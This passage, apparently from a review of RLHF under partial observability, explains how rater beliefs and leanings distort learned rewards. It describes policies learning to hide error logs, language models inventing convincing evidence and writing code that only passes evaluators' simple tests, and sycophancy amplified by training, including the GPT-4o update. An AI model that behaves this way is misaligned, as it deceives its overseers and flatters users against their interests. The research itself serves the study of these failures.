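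A more suspicious rater would prevent this, but suspicion can also lead the learner to choose a worse action. In another version of the example, the installation fails nine times out of ten and the best action is to skip it. A rater with a suspicion of 0.9 mistakes the silence after a skip for a hidden failure, so the learner attempts the installation anyway and lets her see the errors.

In a second example, the assistant has to install Python and then NumPy, a library for numerical work. The default setting logs only errors, so a successful NumPy installation logs nothing. A verbose setting also logs successes, but it produces a long log that the rater would rather not see. When the log shows nothing about NumPy, she has to judge how likely it is that the assistant installed it rather than skipping it. If she puts the probability at 0.1, a success worth 5 looks to her as if it were worth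 0.5, and the assistant chooses verbose logging, which is overjustification. If she puts it at 0.9, the assistant skips the installation, because the same log looks to her as if it were worth 4.5 even when NumPy was never installed.

Installing with the default setting is the best action in both cases, but ordinary RLHF never learns it. Skipping the installation always produces a silent log, while a default installation produces one only when it succeeds. So if the rater prefers a silent log to an error message, skipping looks better than a default installation, no matter how much the rater trusts the assistant.

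In both examples, Lang and colleagues trained policies on a simulated rater's judgements. The policies switched from one behaviour to the other where the theory predicted, except in four settings in the NumPy example. The same incentives apply to events the policy can't control. In another of their examples, the policy learns to hide bad luck and to accept a loss to reveal good luck.

### What a correct belief model recovers

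If the learner knows the rater's beliefs exactly, it can look for a return function that explains her judgements given those beliefs. Unlimited comparisons tell it the value $V(o)$ of every observation, up to a constant, but not always the return of every history. Lang and colleagues prove that a return function $\tilde G$ fits all her judgements exactly when

$$\tilde G=G+G'+c,\qquad \sum_h B(h\mid o)\,G'(h)=0\ \text{ for every } o$$

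where $c$ is a constant and $G'$ is a change in returns that some assignment of rewards to individual states could produce. They call the set of all such changes the ambiguity. If it contains only zero, the comparisons determine the returns as completely as they would for a rater who sees everything.

In the NumPy example the ambiguity is zero, because only one kind of change to the returns would leave the rater's judgements the same, and no assignment of rewards to states can produce it. Roughly speaking, if the learner is given that skipping is worth 0 and that the rater's trust is 0.1, and she values a silent log at 0.5, it can calculate that a silent success is worth 5.

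In the CUDA example, the rater's values remain ambiguous even if the learner models her beliefs correctly. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant would have discarded error messages. Suppose the rater thinks the two cases are equally likely and values this log at 5. She might value success at 5 in both cases, or at 15 when error messages would be discarded and −5 when they would not. Her judgements fit either possibility, and a learner that settles on the second will discard error messages.

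Lang and colleagues compared ordinary training with training that used the simulated rater's exact beliefs:

| Task and chance of success | Rater's belief | Ordinary RLHF | With the correct belief model | Best action found? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA, 50% | Suspicion 0.5 | Hides errors | Hides errors | No |
| CUDA, 10% | Suspicion 0.9 | Installs, errors visible | Skips | Yes |
| NumPy, 50% | Trust 0.9 | Skips | Installs, default log | Yes |
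| NumPy, 50% | Trust 0.1 | Installs, verbose log | Installs, default log | Yes |

The theory predicts ambiguity in both CUDA cases, and Lang and colleagues attribute the correct result in one of them to luck. They also construct a case in which some of the return functions that fit the judgements lead to worse behaviour than ordinary RLHF. Even with a correct model of the rater's beliefs, a learner therefore needs a way to choose among the return functions that fit, or to act cautiously while it cannot.

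They also prove that small errors in the belief model cause only small errors in the inferred returns, provided there is no ambiguity. This is more reassuring than the general results on misspecification, but the guarantee weakens when the rater's beliefs barely distinguish one return function from another. It also assumes that engineers can write down a nearly correct belief model. In these examples, that means choosing a probability or two. For an assistant that works through thousands of files, engineers would need a probability for every possible history given every possible log. Those probabilities would differ from rater to rater, and people don't form beliefs that detailed anyway.

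### Beliefs about features

Lang and Forré therefore assume that a rater thinks in terms of features, such as whether the hand grasped the ball. Let $\lambda_k(h)$ be the extent to which feature $k$ is really present in a history, and $\epsilon_k(o)$ the extent to which she believes it is present after seeing $o$. If $w_k$ is how much she values the feature, then

$$G(h)=\sum_k \lambda_k(h)\,w_k,\qquad V(o)=\sum_k \epsilon_k(o)\,w_k$$

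The same values $w_k$ appear in both formulas, so the learner can work them out from the rater's judgements and beliefs, then apply them to what really happened.

Suppose a robot can grasp a ball and knock over a cup. Relative to a clip where nothing happens, the rater values clip A at 4 and clip B at 1. She believes she saw a grasp in clip A, and a grasp and a fallen cup in clip B. The learner infers that a grasp is worth 4 and a fallen cup −3. If the hand in clip B was only in front of the ball, the true value of that clip is −3, not 1. The learner can work this out even though she never believed she saw a cup fall without a grasp.

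Lang and Forré call a belief model complete when no ambiguity remains. In particular, a model is complete if adding and subtracting the combinations of features that the rater believes she saw can produce every combination that can actually occur. If she had believed that the robot both grasped the ball and knocked over the cup in every clip, the learner would know only that the values of the two events add up to 1.

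The approach assumes that a history's value is a weighted sum of its features. The learner also needs access to the true features, including ones the rater can't judge. If the AI has written a mathematical proof and the relevant feature is correctness, the learner needs accurate information about whether the proof is correct.

Nobody has a list of the features a person uses, so Lang and Forré relax the requirement to get them exactly right. One belief model covers another if it can represent every combination of returns and judgements that the other allows. If a model covers the true one and is also complete, the learner can use it instead and still recover the correct returns. Covering holds if some linear translation from the model's features to the rater's also converts the model's beliefs into hers. Engineers don't have to find this translation, but it has to exist. In one of the paper's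 examples, the rater's features respect a symmetry of the environment, and engineers can cover her beliefs by assuming only that her rewards respect the same symmetry.

A larger set of features is more likely to cover the features the rater uses, but it also leaves the learner more values to determine from her judgements. Covering her features therefore doesn't help if the model is so flexible that many returns fit the same feedback.

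For practical use, Lang and Forré propose adapting a foundation model, a large general-purpose model, to mimic the rater's beliefs, then taking the features from its internal representations. They note a similarity to sparse autoencoders, which linearly translate a language model's internal activity into features people can interpret. They call the proposal preliminary and leave testing it to future work. The adapted model would have to represent what the rater believes separately from what is true, and learn the difference from a source other than her ordinary feedback.

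### Beliefs about the learner's ability

Even a rater who sees an entire clip may judge it by what she thinks will happen afterwards. A car that drives along the edge of a cliff may save time if it drives perfectly, but a clumsy driver should stay well away. In the regret model from the previous section, the rater measures each decision against the best possible play from then on. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, propose that she instead imagines how the trained learner will really behave. In their formula she compares the sums of

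$$A^{\pi_b}(s,a)=Q^{\pi_b}(s,a)-V^{\pi_b}(s)$$

over the decisions in each clip. Here $\pi_b$ is the policy she imagines, and $A^{\pi_b}(s,a)$ is how much better it is to take action $a$ in situation $s$ and then follow $\pi_b$ than to follow $\pi_b$ straight away. If she imagines the best possible policy, the formula reduces to the regret model.

Suppose a safe road is worth 0, and a risky road leads to a junction where one turn wins 1 and the other loses 1. A rater who expects the learner to take the winning turn 90% of the time values the risky road at 0.8 and prefers it. If the learner takes the winning turn only 40% of the time, the risky road is worth −0.2, and her preference teaches the learner to choose a road that loses on average. An overly pessimistic rater steers a capable learner away from a risky road it should take.

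Dandekar and colleagues define the ideal belief as one that leads to the best policy training can produce from a fixed set of clips. It is a theoretical standard, and they do not propose to calculate it. If the rater misjudges the value of one action by $\delta$, they show that the trained policy loses at most

$$\frac{\delta}{1-\gamma}$$

in return, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. With a discount factor of 0.9, an error of 0.1 costs at most 1. The proof covers clips of a single step, judgements without random errors, and a policy that stores a separate decision for each situation and obeys every judgement. For several errors, they replace $\delta$ with the largest one. That is correct if the errors are in different situations. If she overrates one action and underrates another in the same situation, the two errors add up, and the loss can be twice as large.

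They then simulated raters with different beliefs in a seven-by-seven grid with two cliffs and a goal. The learner's noise was the fraction of the time it took a random action, and the rater assumed a noise level that might be wrong. The table gives the average return after training on comparisons among 100 random histories.

| Noise the rater assumed | True noise 0 | True noise 0.1 | True noise 0.3 | True noise 0.5 |
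|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.92 | 3.11 | −4.07 | −8.45 |
| 0.1 | 3.49 | 1.47 | −4.92 | −10.91 |
| 0.3 | 1.71 | −0.88 | −3.70 | −8.18 |
| 0.5 | 3.47 | −0.32 | −4.14 | −7.36 |

A correct belief gave the best result at three of the four noise levels. The exception was a true noise of 0.1, where a rater who wrongly assumed a perfect learner produced a return of 3.11 and one with the correct belief only 1.47, a gap far larger than the margins of error. Among incorrect beliefs, the one closer to the truth wasn't always better. With a true noise of 0.5, assuming 0.1 led to a worse result than assuming none. Dandekar and colleagues explain that at the higher noise levels, raters who expected too little noise taught the learner to walk near the cliffs, and it often fell off. These results support the claim that assuming a perfect learner can do harm, but not that performance falls steadily as the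 belief gets less accurate.

To test whether people judge this way, they had 259 participants compare clips of a simulated self-driving car. Before rating, one group watched the car drive well, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a control group saw neither. Everyone then rated 15 pairs of clips, all showing legal driving. In each pair, one clip showed faster driving that would be dangerous if the car executed it imperfectly, and the other showed slower, more cautious driving.

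Each group had 46 people after attention checks and balancing. The researchers averaged only the answers each person gave with extremely high confidence. People who had seen the crash leaned more towards the cautious clips than people who had seen good driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small (Cliff's delta = 0.31). Without ties, this would mean that a random person from the crash group gave more cautious answers than a random person from the good-driving group about 65% of the time. Neither group differed significantly from the control group.

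Dandekar and colleagues argue that low-confidence answers on online platforms often come from people who are rushing or not paying attention. But the videos may also have affected how confident people felt, in which case the filter kept different kinds of answers in each group. A crash might also make people value caution more, whatever they think of the car's ability. Participants who had seen the crash did write more negatively about the car's skills, according to ratings by GPT-4, which is evidence against this explanation. But this shows only that the video affected beliefs about the car, not that those beliefs caused the whole shift in preferences.

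The study suggests an easy precaution, which is to show raters how the current policy behaves before they judge it. Dandekar and colleagues recommend choosing representative examples, because someone could steer the raters by showing them only successes.

### Beliefs about how the world works

A rater can also be wrong about the consequences of an action. If she avoids a safe shortcut because she thinks it is dangerous, the learner will misread her much as it misreads the driver who doesn't know about the shortcut. In 2026, Shaheen, West and Zhang tested experimentally whether people's understanding of an environment affects their feedback (*Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning*).

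The 211 participants, nearly all from Arizona State University, helped an elf plan a route to a cookie across a grid full of holes. Everyone had the same goal. Each participant played on maps that looked either icy or grassy, and then read either that the ground was stable or that tiles near the holes were slippery. They rated how likely the elf was to slip on a path along the edge, then gave feedback by choosing between two routes, dragging a planned route into a new position, and placing obstacles that stopped the elf and made it plan again. They never saw the elf walk, so they couldn't observe whether the ground was slippery.

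The researchers scored each person's feedback by how much closer it was to the best routes for slippery ground than to those for stable ground. Reading that the ground was safe lowered people's estimates of the danger and moved their feedback towards the shorter routes along the edge. The researchers estimated that the change in beliefs accounted for about 0.59 standard deviations of this shift on grassy maps (95% interval 0.29 to 0.92) and 0.33 on icy maps (0.15 to 0.55). They found no significant difference between the three kinds of feedback, so switching from comparisons to corrections would probably not have removed the problem.

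The instructions also affected feedback in ways that the measured beliefs did not explain, by 0.48 standard deviations on grassy maps and 0.66 on icy ones. Some participants may have done what they thought the researchers wanted, although the instructions described the ground and did not recommend a route. A single question about slipping may also have measured their beliefs imperfectly. The researchers randomised the instructions but not the beliefs, so the estimate of how much of the effect came through beliefs depends more on the statistical model than the estimate of the overall effect does.

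Shaheen and colleagues acknowledge that they used a simple grid and told people something drastic about it, whereas real misconceptions may be subtler. They did not train a learner on the feedback. They cite earlier work by Gong and Zhang, who showed that a learner that ignores a person's false beliefs about an environment can infer the opposite of what she wants. Gong and Zhang proposed estimating the beliefs and the reward together. Letting raters watch the results might correct some misconceptions, but a cautious rater may keep stopping the learner before she can see that the shortcut is safe.

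### Language models that become harder to check

Raters of language models often have all the relevant text but too little time to check it. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured how well people could evaluate the answers a model gave before and after RLHF. They used tasks with known correct answers to distinguish a better model from one that only looked better.

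In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a passage and argued for its choice. Evaluators had three minutes, and the passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, far more than most people can read closely in that time. The 35 evaluators were native English speakers experienced in this kind of work, and they earned more for correct decisions. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and they could write tests and run it. The researchers trained two language models with about seven billion parameters each and had people evaluate answers to 250 questions per task. The evaluators weren't told which answers came from the model after RLHF.

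For the reading task, the researchers used two reward models. One was fitted to people's judgements of similar arguments, and the other was a general model fitted to votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots. The researchers had too few human judgements of programs to fit a reward model for them. But evaluators in a pilot had mostly written a few simple tests, so the researchers rewarded programs for passing the two simplest tests available.

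RLHF barely changed how often the models were correct, but evaluators' approval rose by 6.0 percentage points with the task-specific reward model, 9.4 with the general one and 14.3 in programming. The false positive rate below is the share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted on questions the models got wrong both before and after RLHF.

| Setting | Evaluators' error rate, before → after | False positive rate, before → after |
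|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

With the task-specific reward model, evaluators ended up less accurate than a coin toss. Persuasive wrong answers explain only part of this. The error rate rose by 15.6 points but approval rose by only 6.0, so if the model was correct as often as before, the share of questions on which evaluators rejected a correct answer must also have risen by about 5 points.

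Between 71% and 90% of evaluators, depending on the setting, made more errors after RLHF, so a few gullible people can't account for the results. Evaluators also tried just as hard with the model trained by RLHF. In the reading task they used the full three minutes with both models, and in programming they spent slightly longer and wrote slightly more tests for the RLHF model. When Wen and colleagues rewarded the models for being correct, correctness improved and the remaining errors misled people far less often. This suggests that the flawed reward was responsible, rather than reinforcement learning itself.

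The models' answers changed in ways that fit this explanation. Before RLHF, the reading model sometimes defended one answer and ended up supporting the other, which evaluators noticed easily. Afterwards, its arguments for wrong answers were more consistent and its invented evidence was more convincing. In one case, the evaluator cited statistics it had made up as a reason to agree. Incorrect programs became harder to read and made fewer of the obvious mistakes that evaluators looked for. They could also pass all the tests evaluators wrote. One such program passed only 26.8% of the full test suite, while the pre-RLHF model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% but failed the evaluator's first test.

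Relative to the initial model, this is deceptive inflation as Lang and colleagues define it, since both the apparent quality and the overestimate went up. It can happen without a hidden log, because people without time to check everything have to form beliefs about the rest.

The programming result is weaker evidence about RLHF itself because the reward came from passing two simple tests, not from a model fitted to human judgements. Such a reward directly encourages programs that pass simple tests. Wen and colleagues defend the reward by its correlation of 0.59 with the evaluators' later verdicts. Those verdicts correlated with each other at 0.63 and with true correctness at only 0.49. In the reading task, the reward models did come from human judgements, and the false positive rate rose even more than in the programming task. Both tasks used small models and strict time limits, and the researchers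 did not test more capable evaluators or feedback more detailed than a verdict of right or wrong.

They also tried to detect the wrong programs from the model's internal activity. A similar method had worked almost perfectly on a model deliberately trained to write flawed code, but theirs did little better than chance on the model after RLHF. They suggest developing aids for evaluators instead, such as written critiques, automatically generated tests or debates between models. But *Confirmation Bias* reports two experiments in which simple aids of this kind gave no overall advantage to evaluators who knew that the model was usually, but not always, right. It also reanalyses earlier, more positive results and finds that they probably came partly from evaluators knowing things the models did not, an advantage that shrinks as models improve.

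## Consistent leanings in human judgement and how training enlarges them

Most of the evaluators in Wen and colleagues' experiments made more errors after RLHF, so hiring more people like them would not have solved the problem. Extra judgements cancel errors out only if the errors point in different directions. Raters may instead share a leaning, a consistent pull towards some feature of an answer whatever the feature is really worth. In the comparison formula, a leaning is an extra term $b$:

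$$\ln\frac{P(A\succ B)}{1-P(A\succ B)}=\beta\,[\,G(A)-G(B)\,]+b(A,B)$$

The usual rater model leaves this term out, so the learner mistakes the leaning for a difference in value.

Suppose an answer that corrects a user's mistake is better by 0.5 than one that agrees with it, and the rationality coefficient is 1. Without a leaning, raters prefer the agreeing answer in 38% of comparisons. If every rater has a leaning that adds 1 to the agreeing answer's score, they prefer it in 62%. The observed share typically differs from 62% by about 5 percentage points with 100 comparisons, and by about half a point with 10,000. More data therefore reduces the random error in the learner's estimate but doesn't correct its ranking, which still places the agreeing answer first.

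### Do raters prefer agreement?

Sycophancy is a language model's tendency to agree with users or flatter them when it should correct them. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) found it in five AI assistants and looked for a cause in the human feedback used to train such models. They took 15,000 comparisons from HH-RLHF, a public dataset of crowdworkers' judgements from the AI company Anthropic, and had GPT-4 compare the two answers in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness and how well the answer matched the user's beliefs. They then used logistic regression to estimate how each feature affected the crowdworkers' choices, with the other features held fixed.

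Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors of which answer raters preferred. But no single feature changed the probability that raters would prefer an answer by more than about 6 percentage points, and raters also favoured truthful answers.

Sharma and colleagues also collected 266 common misconceptions and generated persuasive answers that endorsed them. The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored these answers above a correction without an explanation 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction with an explanation higher, but for the hardest misconceptions it still favoured the sycophantic answer 45% of the time. Crowdworkers without internet access also mostly preferred the explained corrections, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. They were judging answers to somebody else, so they had no reason to feel flattered. They may have chosen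 false answers because they found the arguments convincing, rather than because they favoured agreement.

The evidence of such a taste is clearer when people judge answers addressed to them. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated the quality of sycophantic answers 9% higher and said they were 13% more likely to use the model again. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked briefly to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI, and 54.6% then chose to continue with the sycophantic one. These people tended to say that it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say that their choice gave the most useful advice.

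Agreement isn't always a fault, since users are often right. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) therefore re-examined the preference data, using an AI grader to judge whether the user's claim was valid and how far each answer endorsed it. On 299 test examples, the grader matched the majority view of three of the researchers 92% of the time. The table shows how often the preferred answer was the more agreeable one, minus how often it was the less agreeable one, in percentage points.

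| Claims | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

In all three datasets, the two answers were most often equally agreeable. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the evidence weakens the simple explanation that models learn to flatter because raters generally like agreement. Raters strongly favoured unwarranted agreement in some kinds of Chatbot Arena conversation, but showed no such preference, or the opposite one, in Community Alignment, which sampled annotators in five countries. Unlike the 2023 regression, these figures don't control for other qualities of the answers, so agreeable answers may have won partly because they were better in other ways.

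If users in the data are mostly right, agreeing with them is usually warranted, but a reward model may learn from this that agreement is good in general and favor it even when users are wrong. Bhattacharjee and colleagues raised this possibility but did not train models on the data to test it.

### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days after completing the rollout. OpenAI acknowledged in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the updated model validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. Among other changes, the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

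OpenAI's standard evaluations of the update generally looked good, and a small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and launched the update based on the user data. Those data were a poor check on the new reward because both measured whether users liked what they read. If users tend to prefer answers that agree with them, that preference affects both training and testing.

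*Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a post on OpenAI's forum, quotes the company's first statement, in which OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. OpenAI's later account is more detailed, but the company calls it an early assessment. The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, and OpenAI did not report a test that isolated the effect of the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

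### From a leaning to a reward

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out how a leaning of this kind gets from raters into a model's behaviour. They consider a prompt in which the user says something false and divide the possible answers into those that agree and those that correct. The comparisons that matter are between an agreeing answer $y_1$ and a correcting answer $y_0$. Averaging the log odds over such pairs gives a measure of the raters' bias:

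$$B=\mathbb{E}_{y_1,y_0}\left[\ln\frac{P(y_1\succ y_0)}{1-P(y_1\succ y_0)}\right]$$

The average is over answers that the base model, the model before RLHF, would give. If raters follow the Bradley-Terry formula and the learner has unlimited comparisons, the difference in reward within each pair equals the log odds. $B$ then equals how much higher agreeing answers score on average.

Agreeing answers can win most comparisons while $B$ is still negative. Suppose nine tenths of them beat a correction 60% of the time, and the remaining tenth are so bad that they win only 1% of the time. Agreeing answers then win 54% of comparisons overall, but $B$ is about −0.09 because the few very bad answers lower it more than the rest raise it.

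If raters don't follow the formula exactly, the reward model can get some pairs wrong, and a positive $B$ no longer guarantees a higher average reward for agreement. Shapira and colleagues show that it still does if

$$B>\frac{\varepsilon}{\delta(1-\delta)}$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the average error in the predicted win rates and all true and predicted win rates lie between $\delta$ and $1-\delta$. With an average error of 2 percentage points and win rates between 10% and 90%, $B$ must exceed 0.22. That is equivalent to agreeing answers winning about 55.5% of the time, so a leaning as small as some of those in the preference data could fall below the threshold.

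Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons why raters might favour agreement with a false claim. A rater may like an answer that is supportive and saves the user's face, or she may believe the claim herself. If raters often believe the claim, people who rate answers to their own prompts should produce more sycophantic reward models than independent raters do. Chatbot Arena's users vote on answers to their own prompts, and its large figure for invalid moral claims fits this conjecture. But the datasets differ in many other ways, and nobody in these studies has tested the conjecture by giving the same prompts to both kinds of rater.

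### What optimisation adds

RLHF usually combines the reward with a penalty for moving away from the base model, as in InstructGPT. If training finds the best possible compromise, the probability of an answer becomes

$$\pi_\kappa(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\kappa r(x,y)}}{\mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}\big[e^{\kappa r}\big]}$$

Here $\kappa$ is the optimisation pressure, which is higher when the penalty is weaker. Let $A$ be 1 for an agreeing answer and 0 for a correcting one. The new rate of agreement is the average of $Ae^{\kappa r}$ over the base model's answers, divided by the average of $e^{\kappa r}$. Subtracting the old rate gives

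$$\Pr_\kappa(A=1)-\Pr_{\text{base}}(A=1)=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\text{base}}\big(A,\,e^{\kappa r}\big)}{\mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}\big[e^{\kappa r}\big]}$$

So training increases agreement exactly when agreeing answers have a higher average value of $e^{\kappa r}$ than correcting ones.

Suppose 30% of the base model's answers agree with a false claim. Every agreeing answer has a reward of 1, every correcting answer has a reward of 0.5, and the optimisation pressure is 2. Then the rate of agreement after training is

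$$\frac{0.3\,e^{2}}{0.3\,e^{2}+0.7\,e^{1}}\approx 0.54$$

The model gives the agreeing answer 76% of the time at a pressure of 4, and 98% of the time at a pressure of 10. The reward gap of 0.5 corresponds to raters who prefer the agreeing answer 62% of the time. A model can therefore end up agreeing almost always, even though raters preferred the correction in nearly four out of ten comparisons.

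The effect also depends on how often the base model agrees with the false claim before training. If it agrees only 1% of the time, the same rewards and a pressure of 2 raise this to 2.7%. Shapira and colleagues therefore expect little amplification where a model is already confident of the facts.

Weak pressure increases the share of whichever group of answers has the higher average reward. Strong pressure gives more weight to exceptional answers and can reverse the result. Suppose agreeing answers always score 1, while 90% of corrections score 0 and 10% score 3. With a pressure of 0.5, the rate of agreement rises from 30% to 34% because agreement has the higher average. With a pressure of 2, it falls to 7% because the few excellent corrections come to make up most of the answers.

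Engineers can also apply pressure without further training. In best-of-N sampling, the base model writes $N$ answers and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. Let $U(y)$ be the share of the base model's answers that score no higher than $y$. If there are no ties, the rate of agreement changes by

$$N\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\text{base}}\big(A,\,U^{N-1}\big)$$

With the rewards of 1 and 0.5, best-of-N returns an agreeing answer whenever at least one of the $N$ answers agrees, which has probability $1-0.7^N$. That is 51% for two answers, 76% for four and 99.7% for sixteen. Only the order of the scores matters, so even a tiny leaning can have a large effect. The probabilities would be the same if agreeing answers scored only 0.501.

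### Measured reward gaps

Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models favour agreement. They took factual questions and added pressure from the user, such as a tentative suggestion of a wrong answer or the question "Are you sure?" For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 answers when instructed to agree with the user and 64 when instructed to correct the user. Public reward models with 0.4 to 7 billion parameters then scored the answers. The agreeing answers scored higher on average for roughly 30–40% of prompts, and the correcting answers scored higher for the rest.

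The researchers separated the prompts where agreeing answers had scored higher from the rest, then applied best-of-$N$ sampling to another model's answers. As $N$ grew, agreement rose in the first group and fell in the second. A model trained with reinforcement learning also agreed more often than the version it started from.

This supports the second half of the argument, from reward to behaviour, though the test was fairly easy because the same reward model both sorted the prompts and selected the answers. The experiments don't test the first half, because the researchers never measured the bias of the people whose judgements trained the reward models. They also didn't control for length or warmth, which may have differed between answers that agreed with the user and answers that corrected the user. At least one of their example prompts, in which the user asks for the model's favourite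 colour and suggests blue, contains no mistake to correct.

Optimising against a reward model can increase or reduce sycophancy. In 2023, Sharma and colleagues found that Claude 2 repeated users' mistakes more often as its reinforcement learning went on. But when they used the same reward model for best-of-N sampling with another base model, this kind of sycophancy fell. The two findings are compatible because the covariance depends on the base model's answers as well as on the reward. Sycophancy was already present before reinforcement learning began, so earlier training probably contributed.

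### Penalising agreement

Shapira and colleagues also derive a correction. Among all policies that agree with the false claim no more often than the base model does, they look for the one closest in KL divergence to the policy that ordinary RLHF would produce. If ordinary RLHF would increase agreement, this policy comes from subtracting a fixed amount $\lambda$ from the reward of every agreeing answer:

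$$\lambda=\frac{1}{\kappa}\ln\frac{\mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}[e^{\kappa r}\mid A=1]}{\mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}[e^{\kappa r}\mid A=0]}$$

In the worked case $\lambda$ is 0.5, so both kinds of answer have a reward of 0.5 and agreement returns to 30%. Training can still favour the clearer of two corrections, because the penalty doesn't change the differences between answers of the same kind. The penalty also doesn't remove the sycophancy that the base model already had.

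Shapira and colleagues also propose a single penalty for all prompts that contain a false claim, because calculating a separate penalty for each prompt would take a lot of computation. Papadatos and Freedman had earlier found that subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward reduces sycophancy under best-of-N sampling. Shapira and colleagues did not test whether their version preserves more of the benefits of RLHF than cruder penalties.

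Penalising agreement with users' false claims requires a detector that recognises agreement even when the user only implies a belief, and training may exploit the detector's mistakes. It also requires a way to identify which claims are false, because penalising all agreement would teach the model to contradict people who are right.

### When higher scores stop meaning better answers

Sycophancy is one case of reward over-optimisation, in which a policy keeps scoring better on a learned reward while its true performance stops improving or gets worse. The learned score is the true value plus some error, so training towards high scores favours both better answers and errors that raise the score. Early in training, higher scores usually mean better answers, but later the policy produces answers unlike those the raters compared, and a growing share of each gain in score comes from error.

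This can happen even if the raters have no leaning. Suppose the true value of an answer of $\ell$ hundred words is $\ell-\ell^2/8$, which peaks at 400 words and returns to zero at 800. Raters judge this correctly, but they only compare answers of between 100 and 300 words. Over that range the value rises by about 0.5 per hundred words, so a reward model that fits a straight line predicts that an 800-word answer is worth 4. A policy under strong optimization pressure then writes answers of 800 words or more, whose true value is zero or less.

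*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) reviews earlier research on the problem. Gao and colleagues showed that optimising against an imperfect reward model can reduce true performance, and derived scaling laws for the effect. Rafailov and colleagues found similar over-optimisation in methods that train directly on comparisons, so removing the reward model does not prevent it. Other studies found that image classifiers linked gender and activity more strongly than their training data did, and that more data did not always reduce this exaggeration.

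The covariance condition can also be used to predict, before training, which behaviours will increase. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tracked one such increase during training, using AI judges instead of people. They trained copies of a small language model to please judges whose instructions either emphasised or suppressed a value such as supportiveness. The difference between the two groups' rates of unwarranted agreement was 0.34 percentage points after 10 training steps, 1.07 after 250, 1.66 after 500 and 2.95 after 1,000. They had chosen values likely to produce such an effect, so the figures show that the difference grew, but not how large it is in deployed systems.

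### Correcting for length

If raters have a known leaning, engineers can put the missing term $b$ back into the rater model. For length, the learner fits

$$P(A\succ B)=\sigma\big(r(A)-r(B)+\gamma\,[\,\ell(A)-\ell(B)\,]\big)$$

where $\ell$ is the length of an answer and $\gamma$ is the raters' liking for length. It then trains the policy on $r$ alone. The same method works for other aspects of style, such as headings, bullet points or a warm tone. The regression by Sharma and colleagues has this form too, with a coefficient for each of its features.

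Comparisons don't determine how much of the effect of length belongs in $\gamma$, because a reward model reads the whole answer and $r$ can depend on length as well. If we add $c\,\ell$ to $r$ and subtract $c$ from $\gamma$, every predicted choice stays the same. Engineers can remove this ambiguity by requiring $r$ to be unrelated to length, but this assumes that length never has value in itself or as a sign of something else. This is a normative assumption of the kind that Armstrong and Mindermann describe, and engineers cannot test it by collecting more comparisons of the same sort.

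An experiment could separate a liking for length itself from a liking for what longer answers tend to contain. Suppose raters prefer the longer of two answers 65% of the time, which is a log odds of 0.62. Researchers then pad some answers by a similar amount without adding information, and raters prefer the padded version to the original 55% of the time, a log odds of 0.20. Roughly a third of the preference is then for length itself, and the rest is for the content that tends to come with it. A correction that removed the full 0.62 would teach the learner that a complete explanation is no better than one with a step missing.

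Raters have good reason to prefer a longer answer when the extra text helps the reader, such as by covering an exception or showing how to check a result. Rewarding repetition, or a long reply when the user asked for one sentence, is a bias. Many cases are less clear, because a rater who can't check an answer may take its length as a sign of care. That is sensible as long as writers who know more also write more. Once training rewards length, the policy can write longer answers without the care or knowledge that length used to indicate, so a length-bias coefficient measured on the base model's answers may be too low for the trained model's.

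For agreement, the validity labels used by Bhattacharjee and colleagues serve the same purpose as the padding experiment, because they separate agreement that helps the user from agreement that misleads. The researchers suggest checking preference data by the validity of users' claims and reweighting it before training, so that the pressure to agree is not concentrated where users need correction. This is practical when somebody can verify the claims. It is much less clear how to label a dispute between friends when the rater has heard only one side.

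### Evaluators who know the model's answer

Raters may also lean towards whatever the model has just told them. The two experiments in *Confirmation Bias* used questions about law, medicine and Lojban, a constructed language. In the first, 192 people each answered four questions with the help of a chatbot that got three of the four right. After talking to it, people were right 71% of the time, less than the 75% they would have scored by always accepting its answer.

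Half of them had first read the chatbot's arguments for both possible answers. This made no significant difference to their overall accuracy, but an exploratory analysis found that it improved accuracy on questions the chatbot had got wrong.

In the second experiment, 106 freelancers each worked through 48 questions over several weeks. For every question, they gave an initial probability, read GPT-4's answer, and gave another probability. They then researched the question online for about 20 minutes before making a final judgement. GPT-4 was right 75% of the time. Half the participants also received a list of research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer.

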